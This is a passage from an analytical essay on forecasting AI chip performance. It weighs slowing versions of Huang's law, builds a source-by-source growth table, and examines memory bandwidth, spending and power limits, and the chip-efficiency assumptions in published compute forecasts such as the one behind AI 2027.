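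Bitcoin mining is a fixed calculation, but AI researchers can change a neural network to suit the chip, as they did when they learned to train with 4-bit numbers. In a later summary for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote that returns from specialization were still improving in deep learning, partly because of new ways of arranging its calculations. They nevertheless concluded that "optimization gains are non-recurring" and expected any popular application to reach the wall once its methods settled down. They suggested getting around the wall with better packaging, designing whole systems together and new kinds of memory. Nvidia has since pursued the first of these by putting two pieces of silicon in one package.

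Del Sozzo and colleagues report the highest growth rates of the independent estimates, but they too doubt that their trends will continue at the same pace. They describe larger chips and specialized units as short-term solutions that may yield diminishing returns.

### A law that slows down

The Chip Letter's "weak form" of Huang's law, growth faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate, falls between forecasts that the trend will persist and forecasts that it will stop. It fits the slowdown since 2020 and the early history of Moore's law. The Chip Letter also describes Huang's law as useful for understanding the next decade of computing, even for people who reject it as a law.

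To serve as a forecast, however, the weak form needs a rate of decline. The MIT trend is about 0.7 doublings a year. If that rate falls by 5% every year, the next ten years bring 5.6 doublings, or a 49-fold gain, and growth stays above Moore's law for about seven years. If it falls by 10% a year, the total is 4.6 doublings, or a 24-fold gain, and growth drops below Moore's law after about four years. Both cases satisfy the weak form at first, but by the end of the decade chips in the first case are about twice as fast as in the second.

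The two cases also have different long-run limits. When the number of doublings per year shrinks by a constant percentage, the total number of doublings is finite, here 14 in the first case and 7 in the second. Speed would eventually level off at about 16,000 times its starting level in the first case and 128 times in the second. A few years of data could not easily distinguish the two cases, since the gains after three years would be 4.0-fold and 3.7-fold.

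### Forecasting by source

A forecaster can get more information by estimating each source of growth separately. The method has four steps:

1. List the sources of past growth and any plausible new ones.
2. Give each repeatable source a yearly rate, and each one-time source a maximum total gain.
3. Decide how much of each maximum engineers will reach by the forecast date.
4. Multiply the gains together.

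The next table does this for the peak speed of a single GPU over ten years, regardless of number format. The factors for number formats, sparsity and data movement are those derived earlier from Dally's figures. Neither case is a formal confidence limit.

| Source | Cautious case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|
| New process nodes, at their rate since 2012 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Number formats below 4 bits | 2 | 4 |
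| More sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Less energy for moving data | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| More silicon and power per GPU | 2 | 4 |
| All together | 14 | About 170 |

These totals equal growth of about 30% and 67% a year. The cautious case is slower than doubling every two years, and even the upper case reaches a sixth of the thousandfold gain that yearly doubling would produce. Narrower number formats and sparsity account for much of the difference between the two cases.

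Without those two sources, the totals fall to 7 and 21. Nvidia's performance at 16 bits has grown 48% a year since 2020, which would give a 50-fold gain over the decade if it continued. The lower totals suggest that growth in a fixed number format will slow, unless Nvidia gets more from process nodes, silicon and power than the table allows, or finds a source that is not in it.

The greatest risk of this method is leaving out a source of progress. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* attributed almost all GPU progress to smaller transistors and more cores. From physical limits on transistor size, it predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, at a single-precision peak of 100 to 1,000 teraFLOPS. The ordinary 32-bit cores of the H100, released in 2022, reach only 67 teraFLOPS. But its Tensor Cores, which the paper's model left out, reach about 495 in TF32, roughly half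 of the highest predicted limit.

Estimating the gain available from each source therefore works best as a check on a trend line. If the trend line implies a thousandfold gain and the known sources could provide only a 170-fold gain, the forecaster has to assume that engineers will find another factor of about six. They may do so, but the assumption would not be visible from the trend line alone.

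### From peak speed to useful speed

Even a correct forecast of peak speed can mislead, because the third premise is that programs speed up along with the chip, and this is false for programs that wait for memory.

At the MIT study's growth rates of 23% a year for memory bandwidth and 62% for 16-bit arithmetic speed, ten more years would make memory about 8 times as fast and arithmetic about 125 times as fast. Suppose a program now spends half its time on arithmetic and half on memory. After ten years, it would need 0.5/125 + 0.5/8 of its present running time, so it would run about 15 times as fast. If it spent a tenth of its time on memory at the start, it would run about 50 times as fast.

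Programmers and chip designers can partly avoid this problem by using narrower number formats, which let the same bandwidth carry more numbers, though converting to them takes extra work. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that a shortage of memory chips has been raising prices and could slow AI development.

Forecasts based on peak speed can also be too low. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference hardware that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Installing more chips raises both figures, so the gap must come from newer systems having better memory and links relative to their arithmetic speed. One year doesn't reverse an 18-year trend, but a forecaster who looked only at peak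 speed would have greatly underestimated the growth in capacity for agents.

### From one chip to total compute

Huang's law is about the speed of a chip, whereas most AI forecasts are about the total computing power of a company or of the world. That total depends on three things:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak that programs reach

The last factor doesn't affect the growth rate if it stays constant, but the number of chips has a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the speed of a typical chip grew by 36% to 62% a year, the number of chips must have grown between 2.0-fold and 2.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, faster chips would have supplied only 26% to 40% of the growth, and buying more chips would have supplied the rest.

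Spending on chips can't grow that quickly for long. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* compares the prices of two generations of Nvidia systems. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion, or about $45,000 per petaFLOPS. Its successor, built from racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, cost about $22,000 per petaFLOPS. Compute per dollar therefore doubled in about two years, a growth rate of 1.42-fold a year.

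The largest training systems grew much faster than that because companies spent more on each one. The essay calculates that if costs kept rising 2.35-fold a year, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that once spending stops rising, growth in training compute would drop from 3.55-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. On a fixed budget, compute would grow only as fast as speed per dollar. The MIT estimate for 16-bit speed per dollar implies a 31-fold gain in ten years, and Epoch AI's implies a 14-fold gain.

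Electricity imposes a similar limit. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A company that can't get more power can add computing capacity only by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. The speed per watt of Nvidia's best GPUs has grown 55% a year over the long run, but 20% a year since the A100. Over ten years, the first rate would give an 80-fold gain and the second a sixfold gain.

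For these reasons, careful forecasters treat chip performance as one of several inputs. Epoch AI, for example, splits its forecast of training compute into six inputs, including investment and hardware performance per dollar.

### Growth rates in published forecasts

The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, shows how much the choice of chip growth rate matters. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing performance. It projects that the stock will rise from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. This rate combines growth of 1.35-fold a year in chip efficiency, taken from Epoch AI's historical trend, with growth of 1.65-fold a year in chip production.

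Efficiency here means performance per unit of chip area. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area would rise only 2.5-fold in three years. Performance per GPU would rise sixfold, or 82% a year. Using that rate in the forecast instead of 35% would count the increase in chip size twice, because the production figures already measure total chip area.

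The table uses Dean's yearly production figures to rerun the forecast. It starts with the 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and adds the output of 2025 to 2027 at different rates of improvement, without subtracting retired chips.

| Growth a year in performance per area | Stock at the end of 2027 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| 9.6% (process nodes only) | 64 |
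| 35% (Dean's assumption) | 101 |
| 41% | 110 |
| 62% | 155 |
| 100% | 260 |

Replacing the 35% improvement rate with a doubling every two years would change the result by about a tenth. Doubling every year would multiply it by 2.6, and no improvement would roughly halve it. The forecast is fairly robust because it covers only three years and because much of the growth comes from making more chips. It also assumes that AI-assisted chip design will slightly raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100.

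Dean's forecast for Rubin was too high for 16-bit numbers and too low for 8-bit ones. It predicted 6 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, about six times the H100's speed, but Nvidia's preliminary figure is 4, about four times the H100's. At 8 bits, Nvidia's figure is almost nine times the H100's.

A forecast for the 2030s depends much more than a shorter one on whether something like Huang's law continues. Dean expected limited capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory to hold production growth to 1.65-fold a year through 2027. After that, Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip performance improves at a constant 35% a year, it accounts for 37% of the doublings in compute before the slowdown and 57% after it.

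Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that manufacturers could probably supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, but that the true number could be anywhere from 20 million to 400 million. If the central estimate assumes that chips improve at close to the 36% a year Epoch AI measured, using the MIT rate for six years would multiply the estimate by 2.9, which stays within the range. Under the same assumption, yearly doubling, the one-year version of Huang's law, would multiply it by 10, far above the upper end.

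Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a newer forecast that builds on the AI 2027 work, shows growth in global AI compute slowing from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause is a limited supply of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, a constraint that better chip design can't remove. The forecast also states AI compute in gigawatts, so converting its totals into operations per second requires an assumption about efficiency. Each gigawatt would deliver 2.5 times as much computing after five years if efficiency improved at the recent rate of 20% a year, or 9 times as much at the long-run rate of 55%.
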